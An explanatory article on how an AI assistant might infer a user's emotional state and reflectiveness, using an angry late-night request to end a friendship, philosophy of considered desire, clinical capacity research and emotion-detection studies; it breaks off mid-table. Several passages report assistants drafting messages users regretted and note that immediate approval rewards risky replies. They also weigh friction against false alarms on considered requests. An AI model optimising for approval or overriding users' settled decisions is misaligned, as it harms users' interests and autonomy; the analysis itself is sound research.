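# Inferring a user's emotional state and reflectiveness from a conversation

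## What an assistant tries to infer, and why

People bring requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in different moods and after different amounts of thought. Inferring a user's emotional state and reflectiveness means estimating what the person feels and to what extent the request results from weighing reasons, based on the conversation and any other records the system has. The aim is to distinguish requests the person will stand by from those they will want to take back.

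Suppose that at 1:40 a.m. a user types, "Write to her and tell her we're done. Ten years of this. I'm sick of it. Send it now." The message would end a ten-year friendship, and the assistant can send it from the user's email account.

At least two situations could have produced those words, and the text doesn't show which one did. In one, the user quarrelled with the friend an hour ago and has thought about nothing else since. In the other, the user is a nurse on a night shift who decided months ago that the friendship had to end, and she is writing at 1:40 because that is when she has her break. Her sentences are short because she is typing on a phone with ten minutes to spare, and angry because she is still angry with her friend.

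The message after the quarrel is an *impulsive request*, one the user has not thought through and would probably withdraw or change after reflection. The nurse's is a *considered request*, one the person has thought through and would stand by later, however it is worded. Advice to wait a day might keep the first user from losing a friend, but it would be slightly insulting to the nurse, who has already thought about the request for months.

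### Why the difference matters

An assistant needs the distinction only if it is meant to do more than carry out instructions, which developers say they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its assistant to behave, asks Claude to attend to what users want right now and the deeper goals behind it, to respect their right to decide matters within their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. In its example, a user needs some code fixed or their boss will fire them, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

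With the code, these aims mostly call for the same response. With the message to the friend, the right response depends on the user. Sending it respects the nurse's decision and probably serves her long-term interests too, but the user fresh from the quarrel may well want the opposite next week. An assistant cannot apply the guidance here without some estimate of which user it is helping. Yet Askell and colleagues warn that Claude should not make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and they consider excessive caution a real drawback. They write that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to the test at issue here, though they apply it to dependence on the assistant and not to single requests.

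OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar policy. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), the public rules for its models, an assistant may politely push back when it can reasonably infer that a request goes against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. Both companies are describing how they intend their models to behave, and both concede that the models do not always behave that way.

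There is some evidence that people send messages like this one and regret it. Anthropic ran automated classifiers over about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values. In a group of 50 cases where users seemed to have acted on the output, they had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many said soon afterwards that they regretted it, or that the message "wasn't me". These cases show that some users regret such messages, but not how many people sent an angry message and were glad of it, since someone in the nurse's position has little reason to come back and report that all went well.

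The same research gives a reason to distrust satisfaction in the moment. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than usual. The rate was lower than usual when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment. Anthropic notes that users who rate conversations may not be typical, but a system that learned only from immediate approval would learn to give responses that carry this risk.

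These inferences matter more when the assistant can act for the user. If it only drafts a message, the user still has to copy the text, open another app and press send, and some people will cool off before they finish. An assistant that sends the message itself removes those steps. OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep working between chats, can already sign in to websites with saved passwords and, in the US, check out in online shops. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they will soon have their own email addresses. OpenAI aims to leave important decisions to the user, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The user approves every purchase, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a further security check on each payment.

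Asking for approval is a sensible safeguard against an agent that buys the wrong thing. It helps much less when the user is furious at 1:40 a.m., because they will approve what they want at that moment. The request is also clear enough that it wouldn't prompt the usual clarifying question, but the user may not stand by it tomorrow.

An assistant can sometimes reduce the risk of a mistake by choosing an action that is easy to undo. OpenAI prefers such actions, and lists spending money, sending emails and deleting files among the side effects that call for care. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the recommended reply offers to archive them instead. But a message that the friend has already read can't be taken back. OpenAI also points out that constantly asking people to confirm trivial actions may train them to click yes automatically. If the assistant is to interrupt only some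 requests, it needs a way to choose which ones, and this is the reason to infer the user's state.

### Three inferences that are easy to run together

Concluding from someone's angry sentences that they don't mean what they wrote takes three inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even when the others are right.

*Affect* is a person's emotional state. Researchers describe it either with named emotions, such as anger or grief, or with two scales. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and *arousal* is how calm or agitated the person is. Fury and gloom are equally unpleasant, but gloom is much calmer. The message about the friendship seems to show low valence and high arousal. That reading could be wrong, since some people always write in clipped sentences and others ask for a harsh tone while calm. But it is right in both histories above, so even a perfect emotion detector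 would label both the nurse and the user who has just quarrelled "angry" and would not help tell them apart.

*Reflectiveness* is the degree to which a particular request comes from weighing reasons, though accounts differ on what the weighing has to involve. Strong anger can crowd out other considerations, but it doesn't prove that a user hasn't reflected, because it can also result from reflection. The nurse, for example, became angry after thinking back over ten years of friendship. Calm doesn't prove reflection either, since someone in an excellent mood can order a sofa after a few seconds' thought.

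A user who makes a request without reflection won't necessarily disown it later. People ask for a song or a takeaway all day without weighing the decision, and they stand by nearly all of these requests. Even the user who has just quarrelled might look back in a year and feel only relief. That request would be unreflective but not impulsive in the sense used here, which also requires that the person would probably take it back. Someone can also deliberate for months and still regret the result.

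Correctly inferring a user's state does not always settle how an assistant should respond. *Beyond Tools* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2025) interviewed seven people who use language models heavily in everyday decisions, two of whom had consulted them about impulse purchases. One woman knew that her purchase was irrational, wanted to hear it from someone else, and did not buy. A male student took his impulse purchases to the model instead of his friends because he expected it to help him justify them. Seven interviews cannot show how common either habit is. But both users already knew that they were acting on impulse, so detecting the impulse would have told them nothing new, and it would not have settled whether the assistant should help with the purchase or argue against it.

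A system that measures agitation provides, at best, evidence for the step from text to emotion. Anyone who wants to use it to hold back a message needs separate evidence for the other two steps, about deliberation and about what people later endorse.

### Passing states and lasting traits

Anger at 1:40 a.m. is a state that may pass by breakfast, whereas a quick temper is a trait that will still be there next year. Reflectiveness can also be understood as either a state or a trait. In ordinary speech, "impulsive" usually describes a person's character, but here it describes a single request, because a rash person can spend six months deciding to end a friendship and a careful person can send a terrible email after one bad phone call.

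Some conditions, such as vulnerability, fall between a mood and a character trait. A divorce or a serious illness can last for months, and people going through one still make decisions they have thought through. Anthropic's classifiers rated vulnerability on a scale from a stable user with good support to someone in acute crisis, and they put roughly 1 in 300 conversations at the severe end.

One conversation can be decent evidence of how a person feels tonight, but it is very weak evidence of what they are generally like. A system's estimate of the user's current state should expire. If the system stores "impulsive" as a fact about the user, one bad night will affect how it treats every later request, including those the user has weighed for weeks.

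### The signals

Four kinds of evidence might be relevant to the request. The emotion expressed in the text suggests how the user feels. Their wording and speed may indicate whether they have deliberated, for example if they give reasons and consider alternatives, or if they reply within seconds. A late hour may suggest that they are tired and alone with a grievance, or just that they work nights. Their history might show that they have mentioned the friendship every few weeks since spring, or that they have never mentioned it.

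OpenAI already tells its models to use evidence of this sort when interpreting instructions, including contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history where it is available. It also mentions the time between messages, but only as a cue to whether someone has changed the subject. Of the four signals, history seems the most likely to distinguish the nurse from the user who has just quarrelled. It can do so only if she has discussed the friendship with the assistant before, since the assistant would have no record of a conversation with her sister.

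### The ways to be wrong

A system that sorts requests into impulsive and considered can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is treating a considered request, such as the nurse's, as impulsive. She then meets *friction*, meaning a question, prompt or delay before her request is fulfilled, and has to justify to software a decision she settled long ago. The system can also *miss* an impulsive request by treating it as considered, in which case the message after the quarrel is sent and the friend reads it in the morning.

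Two figures describe how well the system avoids these mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of impulsive requests that it flags, so high sensitivity means few misses. *Specificity* is the share of considered requests that it leaves alone, so high specificity means few false alarms. Neither figure is useful alone, because a system that flagged every request would have perfect sensitivity but would also delay every considered request, including those from nurses.

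*Precision* is the share of flagged requests that really are impulsive. It is the figure to use when deciding what to do about a flag, because it gives the chance that the flag is correct. It depends on both the system and the *base rate*, the share of all requests that really are impulsive. When impulsive requests are rare, even a fairly accurate system may raise mostly false alarms, because there are so many more considered requests that it could flag by mistake.

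Anthropic's study found severe potential for what it terms action distortion, where Claude's contribution could lead people to act against their own values, in about 1 in 6,000 conversations. That figure can't serve as a base rate for impulsive requests, because a request can be impulsive without any help from Claude. The study does show why relying on a single rate can mislead. The rate of potential distortion of beliefs, values or actions was close to zero in conversations about software development and about 9.5% in those about relationships and lifestyle. If impulsive requests vary anywhere near as much by topic, a precision figure from all of an assistant's traffic would be of very little use for judging a request to write a message that ends a friendship.

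## Deciding what would count as a correct inference

To score a system on the 1:40 a.m. message, researchers need a correct answer to compare its output against, which they call the *ground truth*. The designers of a spam filter can get this fairly easily by asking people which emails they didn't want. Here, researchers must first decide what makes a request considered. Philosophers have given at least four answers, which lead to different conclusions about the message to the friend.

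### Four accounts of a considered request

On the simplest account, a request is considered if the person deliberated before making it. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* treats choice as a desire that results from deliberating about things in our power, and acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary but not chosen. By this test the nurse's request is considered, because she has weighed the friendship for months, and the request after the quarrel is not. The test concerns the past, so knowing exactly what the user feels at 1:40 would not settle it. It also doesn't specify how good the deliberation has to be. Someone who spends months collecting grievances without looking at the other side has deliberated in a sense, but may only have become angrier.

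Harry Frankfurt asked instead what attitude a person takes towards their own desires. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguishes ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, from *second-order volitions*, which are wishes about which desire should move one to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want that craving to move him to act. His willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Endorsing a desire this way takes no time, and Frankfurt allows that people may do it capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake.

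So the user fresh from the quarrel could pass Frankfurt's test. If they are furious and think their anger is overdue, they endorse the desire behind the message. The nurse could fail the test if she decided months ago to end the friendship but hates how bitter she has become and wishes something other than bitterness were making her write. Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that Frankfurt had not explained why it should have special authority. The objection is especially strong for anger, which can produce both the wish to send the message and the approval of that wish.

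A wish may also count as considered because it lasts. Michael Bratman, in work collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), argues that a person's standing plans and policies speak for them because they tie the person's conduct together over time. On a view like this, if the nurse has wanted to end the friendship since spring, it matters little whether she ever thought it through. But people also hold grudges for a long time, often without examining them, and some sound decisions are only an hour old. If the quarrel began when the friend admitted to stealing from the user for years, the user has an excellent reason to want to end the friendship, even though the wish is new.

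The most demanding standard is what the person would want if they were calm and informed. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton later asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Anthropic's phrase "would endorse on reflection" is close to this idea. By this standard, the nurse can be mistaken even after months of honest thought. Suppose the friend has been cold for a year because of an illness she has hidden from everyone. The nurse has deliberated, she endorses her wish, and it hasn't changed since spring, but she would probably drop it if she knew about the illness. The assistant doesn't know about it either, and evaluators can't score software against what a fully informed person would want when they have no way to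 find that out.

If we call a request "considered" when the person has weighed it and would stand by it later, we are combining deliberation with a prediction of stability. This definition is practical because an assistant may be able to learn whether a user has thought about a decision and whether they change their mind, but has almost no chance of learning what they would want if they knew everything.

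### What anger can get right

There is a serious case against treating agitation as interference, as the calm-and-informed account does, and discounting it when asking what a person really wants. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgments about what matters to a person's life. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses Huckleberry Finn, who reasons that he ought to hand over Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but finds he can't. Huck responds to Jim as a person in his feelings but not in his reasoning. Similarly, the user fresh from the quarrel may have spent ten years calmly explaining away the friend's contempt (she was tired, she has a hard job), and tonight's anger may be their first accurate response to it.

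Calm reasoning can also go wrong. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to write down why they liked or disliked each of several posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. A few weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who hadn't. Wilson's explanation is that people rely on the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the real reasons they like something. The result is only weak evidence about the message, because the experiment involved posters rather than a friendship and nobody in it was angry.

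Anger is still not reliable. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The talk becomes heated and they part in anger. Afterwards he realises that his grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, which made his remarks harsher. Although that wish was real and had formed over several weeks, Velleman thinks he could fairly say that it was his resentment speaking, not him. If the user at 1:40 is in that position, the anger does reveal something true about them, but they have yet to decide what to do about it.

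A builder should not let detected anger alone lower the system's estimate of a user's reflectiveness. Doing so treats calm as the standard, and many of the resulting mistakes will fall on people with good reason to be angry.

### Four labels a builder could collect

Whichever account a builder prefers, they need something they can record. One option is to ask the user at the time, "Is this something you've been thinking about for a while?" The answer is a *first-party label*, meaning the person's own report of their state. It is the most direct evidence of deliberation, since only the nurse knows about her months of thought, and she can answer in one word. But it measures what people believe about themselves and are willing to say. The user who has just quarrelled may sincerely answer that they have been thinking about it for ten years. Once users learn that "yes" gets the message sent, some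 will also say yes without reading the question.

Asking later whether the person regrets the choice seems to avoid this problem, because they have calmed down and have nothing to gain, but their answer also depends on how the choice turned out. The nurse may regret a careful decision if her friend responds by turning their acquaintances against her, while a user who sent the same words in a rage may be delighted if the friend apologises the next morning. A better follow-up would ask separately whether the person is sorry about what happened and whether they would decide the same way again knowing only what they knew then. Even this relies on memory, which the outcome can affect.

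The timing of the follow-up matters too. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in "The Experience of Regret" (1995) that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. If so, a survey after one day would make sending the message look worse than a survey after five years would. A system that follows up only on messages it sent will also never hear from the nurse it talked out of sending one. Deleted posts are an easier sign of regret to collect, but people delete things for many other reasons.

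A builder could also hold a request for an hour or a night and see whether the user withdraws it, as some Twitter users did when the site asked them to review a harsh reply. Reversal after a pause measures only whether the request is stable over that interval, and a grudge can last overnight as easily as a careful decision. Some users will withdraw a request for reasons other than second thoughts. The nurse's break might end at two, or she might lose patience and send the message from another app, and the system would record a change of mind. Users may also read the pause as disapproval, which would help cause the reversal it is meant to detect. To learn anything general from pauses, the builder would have to hold some requests at random, including ones that look carefully considered, and this would burden people like the nurse.

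The easiest label to collect is a *third-party label*, in which an annotator or another model reads the conversation and judges whether the request looks impulsive. It measures what the text conveys to a reader, who may disagree with the writer about what the writer felt. Both histories behind the message at 1:40 produced the same words, so a single label for those words will be wrong about one of the two users, even if ten readers agree on it.

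For most purposes, the best of these options is probably to have users label their own state during the conversation twice, once at the time and once some weeks later, and to ask them about the outcome separately. If the two labels conflict, it is more honest to leave the case unlabelled and report how many such cases there were.

### Regret and vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, used two of these labels, regret and outside judgment, on more conversations than people could label by hand. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as pure coding help, and kept 110,233 of the 1.5 million, or about 7%.

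A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered circumstances that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. Where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, Opus also checked for signs that distortion had actually happened. It also wrote short descriptions of the behaviour, which the researchers grouped by similarity. A model summarised each group so that nobody had to read private conversations.

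The vulnerability scale is the closest to a measure of emotional state and reflectiveness, since Sharma and colleagues define vulnerability as "a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy". The scale runs from stable users to those in acute crisis. In between, a mild rating means some stress with good coping, and a moderate rating means acute distress, major disruption or compromised decision-making capacity. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 40 conversations rate as mild and about 1 in 55 as moderate.

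Some of the instructions to the model are sensible and would help the nurse, such as the warning not to take typos and fragmented writing as distress, because people type that way on phones. But the scale does not measure reflectiveness. One of its examples of moderate vulnerability is a parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukaemia. The parent is falling apart inside, yet makes a very considered request for questions to ask the doctors about treatment.

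Sharma and colleagues counted a conversation as "actualised action distortion" only if the user had taken a specific action because of Claude's influence, and had either expressed regret or recognised that the action did not reflect their own judgment. The regretted messages to relatives and former partners fall into this category. Opus found it in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample.

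That figure is probably a lower bound, because the model could count regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation. It would not count someone who sent the message, lost the friend and never came back, or someone who complained in a new chat. The initial filter also misses cases. When the researchers tested it on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it discarded about 12% of those with a moderate or severe rating on any scale.

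Some of the 270 may also be false positives. Sharma and colleagues had only a few positive examples on which to check the regret classifier. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious cases while they were searching for real ones. That argument is reasonable but rough, because the rate is so low that wrongly flagging 1 conversation in 10,000 would account for more than half of the 270.

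The figure has a more basic problem as a count of impulsive requests. The instructions require the user to connect the regret to Claude, so they exclude someone who dictated the message in a rage and blames only themselves the next day, even though that request was impulsive. They also exclude a free choice that merely turned out badly, yet they accept "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" as a clear positive. That sentence reports a bad outcome but doesn't show whether the user had thought it through. Users may also express no regret even when something has gone badly wrong, as was true of most users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, because most still held those beliefs.

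To validate the seven scales, one person rated 50 conversations on each, giving 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. Opus matched the person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". A one-level error can also matter a great deal, because it can confuse someone who is coping well (mild vulnerability) with someone who may be unable to decide well (moderate vulnerability).

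Even perfect agreement between the model and the human labeller would not have shown that the ratings matched the users' own view, because nobody asked the users. The labeller read the same transcripts as the model and had no information about the users' lives before or after the conversation. If both mistook the nurse for someone in distress, their agreement would count as a success. The finding that signs of actual distortion became more common as vulnerability rose has a similar weakness, since the same model made both judgments from the same text. Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews and analysis across several sessions, which would begin to address this problem.

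### How well clinicians recognise impaired capacity

Outside judgment might work better if the judges were trained and could question the person face to face. Doctors do this when they decide whether a patient has *decision-making capacity*, which most definitions divide into four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options and expressing a choice. The systematic review *Assessment of decisional capacity* (2025) counts 23 formal tests, but in everyday practice clinicians often rely on their impression.

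*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) reviewed 43 prospective studies and found that 26% of patients on general medical wards lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. Clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked it. When they did judge a patient incapable, they were usually right. They were about eight times as likely to make that judgment about an incapable patient as about a capable one. Together these figures imply that they wrongly judged only about 5% of capable patients incapable. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* points out that it isn't clear how many of the missed cases reflect failure to notice incapacity and how many reflect reluctance to diagnose it.

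Later studies are no more encouraging. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* (Sugano, Okuyama and colleagues, 2015) reports on structured interviews with 114 patients in Japan who were about to start chemotherapy or had just started it. The interviews found some degree of incapacity in 28 patients. The patients' own physicians identified 3 of the 28 and did not wrongly identify anyone else. Half of the 28 had the mildest level of impairment, which makes the misses more understandable.

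The gap was also wide in intensive care. Radigan (2019), in *Decision-Making Capacity in the ICU*, describes a study by Bertrand and colleagues in which 213 clinicians in 19 French units heard a ten-minute talk on what capacity means and then assessed 206 patients. Physicians judged 45% of the patients capable, while an independent assessor using formal tests judged 17% capable. Disagreement was most likely over patients who were fairly alert, which suggests that clinicians mistook alertness for capacity. Radigan also quotes a philosopher who, during weeks in intensive care, sat up in bed with the *London Review of Books* and answered questions sensibly, but later wrote that nobody should have considered her fit to take part in decisions. Her composed manner misled her doctors, much as clipped, angry sentences might mislead an assistant about the nurse.

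Clinicians also disagree. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five specialists each interviewed 34 outpatients with schizophrenia and scored the four abilities. Correlations between pairs of specialists ranged from -0.01, which is effectively no relationship, to 0.65. Part of this spread may be because each specialist used scenarios from their own field. Two structured interviews in the same study agreed with each other much better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.92, which suggests that asking everyone the same questions helps.

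A more worrying bias is judging a patient's capacity by whether they agree with the doctor. *End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer* reports the suggestion that clinicians presume capacity when a patient accepts the treatment on offer. *Going home?*, a study of hospital discharge for people with dementia, found that patients who disagreed with the clinical team were likely to be assessed as lacking capacity. An assistant could easily make the same mistake by rating a request as impulsive because it would advise the user against it.

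The formal tests are also open to dispute. They can find incapacity where there is none, as *End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer* also notes, so the 17% in intensive care may be too low. The most widely used capacity interview relies mainly on intellectual abilities and, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, leaves out the possibility that emotion is a useful guide to a decision. *Unreasonable reasons* argues that no test can remove the assessor's own values, because someone still has to judge whether a patient's emotions affect their thinking "in reasonable or appropriate ways". The dispute about anger involves the same kind of judgment.

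Capacity, the ability to weigh a decision, also differs from reflectiveness, which is how much the person used that ability this time. The user who has just quarrelled can almost certainly understand the message, see how it will affect the friendship and name the alternatives. They would probably pass a capacity test at 1:40 a.m. and may still regret the message by breakfast. Conversely, a patient with dementia may have wanted for decades to stay in her own home, and thought hard about it, but be unable to follow tonight's discussion of her discharge.

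The two findings also have different consequences. When a doctor finds that a patient lacks capacity, someone else may decide for them. A person who has capacity may decide rashly, and England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 states that an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. An assistant that correctly infers that a user is acting on impulse therefore has a reason to ask a question or suggest waiting, but the decision still belongs to the user.

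## Reading emotion from the text

The message sent at 1:40 a.m. is plainly angry, and a language model will label it that way. But before an assistant treats the anger as a sign that the user hasn't thought the request through, it needs to know what the user feels and how closely that feeling is linked to acting rashly. Models are very good at spotting emotional language, mediocre at inferring what the writer felt, and poor at judging how agitated the writer was. Agitation seems the most relevant of these to a rash request.

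### How a model assigns an emotion

The easiest method is to give a language model the message and a list of emotions, and have it answer yes or no to each. This needs no training data, and builders can change the list at any time. They can also train a classifier by collecting texts that people have labelled and adjusting a model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

A newer approach uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word or piece of a word, instead of its answer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed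 patterns that are common in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of activations, called an emotion vector. To check a new message for anger, one measures how far its activations point in the "angry" direction.

Across 45 emotion words, the vectors' main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a similar valence axis in two small open models, so that axis isn't unique to Claude.

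A model's activations also reflect emotions that the text doesn't name. For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. Keeman then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, on six small open models. The probes separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. They were slightly less accurate at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, scoring 1–7% lower than on texts that named the emotion. *TEMPER* (2026) reports that a probe also identified emotional rewordings of quantitative problems almost without error.

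So noticing emotional content is no longer the difficult part. But in all of these experiments, the correct answer was the emotion the text was meant to convey, so "grief" could be correct even if nobody was grieving.

Another problem with reading the user's mood from activations is that the readout may pick up someone else's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues, who were mainly trying to explain Claude's own behaviour, found that readings at the end of a user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with readings just before Claude's reply, because the later activations reflect the tone of the reply. Claude has one representation for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's, and neither is specific to the user.

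In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and asks for help getting more. The activation of Claude's "terrified" vector rises as it processes the user's words. That makes sense as a response to the danger, but it would be wrong to infer that the user is terrified, since their message is cheerful.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's mood inside the model, which would help with a user who is upset but writing about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which some characters hid their emotions or talked about other things. It did well on new dialogues of the same kind, but in ordinary documents the passages it responded to most had little discernible emotion, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training data. Claude can still look back at an angry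 sentence earlier in the chat, but it has no known internal representation that tracks the user's mood throughout the conversation.

### Perceived emotion and felt emotion

Most emotion datasets use third-party labels, since it is cheap to pay strangers to read posts and hard to reach the people who wrote them. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict the annotators' judgments, because training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its outputs and their labels. Suppose the annotators mark the nurse's message as angry and agitated, when she is angry but quite calm, having settled the matter months ago. Training will then move the classifier's output away from the right answer. More data of this kind makes the classifier better at predicting annotators' labels, but it makes the classifier better at identifying the nurse's emotions only where the annotators are right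 about her.

A prompted model may avoid some of this because its training text includes many first-person accounts of how people felt. But inspecting its labels won't show whether it has. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders chose between the emotion an author had disclosed and the one a language model had assigned. Two of the three picked the model's label more often. They found its labels more specific and closer to textbook definitions of the emotions, but a label can have both qualities without matching what the author felt.

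The direct way to test whether a reader has identified the emotion in a text is to ask the person who wrote it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or "neutral" if it expressed none. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

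Li and colleagues scored the results in two ways. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because most posts don't express most emotions. If 5 posts in 100 express anger, a reader who never ticks "anger" agrees with the authors 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the study, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions, for both people and models.

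*F1* combines precision (here, how often the author agrees when a reader ticks an emotion) with sensitivity (how many of the author's emotions the reader finds). It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

*Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores for each emotion, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. The models scored 0.40, the demographically similar readers 0.32 and the dissimilar readers 0.28.

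The models' lead comes almost entirely from sensitivity, which was 0.50 against 0.29 for similar readers. Both had a precision of 0.38, so the models found more of the authors' emotions by selecting more emotions overall, and each selection was no more likely to be right. The models also judged only 0.1% of posts neutral, while the authors judged 6.3% neutral. The prompt may partly explain this, since answering yes or no 28 times gives a model many chances to find an emotion. But an assistant with the same tendency would find emotions in many requests that have none.

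Few people could reliably tell joy from excitement in somebody else's post. Merging the emotions into seven broad groups raises the scores, but only up to 0.54 for the models and 0.47 and 0.45 for the two sets of readers. Many of the remaining errors come from posts that say little about feelings. One person introduced a pet dove by name and species and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

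The writers labelled the emotion they thought their post expressed, so the study doesn't quite test what they felt. More than half of the posts included images. Li and colleagues judged that about 9% of the writers' labels had no reasonable connection to the post, but they sensibly kept those labels, since an outsider's disbelief doesn't show that the writer is wrong.

### Newer models and better tests

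Models have improved since 2024, but there is still a gap between what readers infer and what writers say they felt. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe a recent emotional event from their lives and label what they had felt. The descriptions averaged about 95 words. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 0.51 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.50, compared with 0.45 for human observers. On positive emotions, the models scored 0.50 and 0.48 and the observers 0.47. These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones because the texts and the lists of emotions differ. In both studies, models did somewhat better than human strangers but were still far from the writer's own account.

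Having the model reason about the user's situation before it picks a label may not close the gap, and could make its labels worse. In a similar test, Sun and colleagues had each model write out how the person had probably judged the event, such as who was to blame and whether it was under control, and then gave it that reasoning along with the story. Average F1 per story on negative emotions fell by about 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.2. The models' reasoning tended towards exaggerated emotional language, which may have misled them. Human observers also tended to overestimate how urgent the events were. For a message that ends "Send it now", either error would make the user look more worked up than they are.

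*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) separates what writers felt from what they put into words. The 7,200 posts came from 1,101 people, who labelled both the emotion they had felt at the event behind the post and the emotion the post expressed. Outside readers then labelled 1,440 of the posts, with three readers for each post. The readers agreed with one another (F1 of 0.57) more than with the writer (0.47), and taking a majority vote raised agreement with the writer only to 0.48. The readers evidently share many of their mistakes, so hiring more readers won't correct them. A small model trained on the writers' own labels scored 0.51.

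In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author felt differed from the one they expressed. Readers scored 0.25 lower on those posts and the model scored 0.21 lower, though some emotions had very few such posts. Authors tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added feelings they hadn't had. An assistant should therefore expect some people to write more pleasantly than they feel, and a polite request could come from someone who is very angry.

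Knowing what had happened helped readers most. Their F1 was 0.61 where their guesses about the event were closest to the author's description, and 0.34 where they were furthest off. The message about the friendship mentions no event apart from "ten years of this", so its readers would have to guess what happened.

Anger is one of the easier emotions to recognise. In Li and colleagues' study, agreement with authors was relatively high for anger. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, found the same in 2,148 written customer-service chats between 179 people and a human operator posing as a chatbot. Participants' own labels often differed from outside readers', but matched best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger. An assistant that labels the 1:40 message "angry" is therefore probably right. But that label fits both the nurse and the user who has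 just quarrelled, so emotion can distinguish them only by how agitated each one is.

### Why agitation is hard to see

Outsiders are worst at reading arousal. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on outside listeners' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on 273 unacted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own valence and arousal straight after talking. Some models used the audio and others used only a transcript.

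The score was the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which is like an ordinary correlation but is also lower when estimates are systematically too high or too low, or vary too little. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Estimate | Compared with | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model | Observers' ratings | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Transcript models | Observers' ratings | 0.11 | 0.62 to 0.64 |
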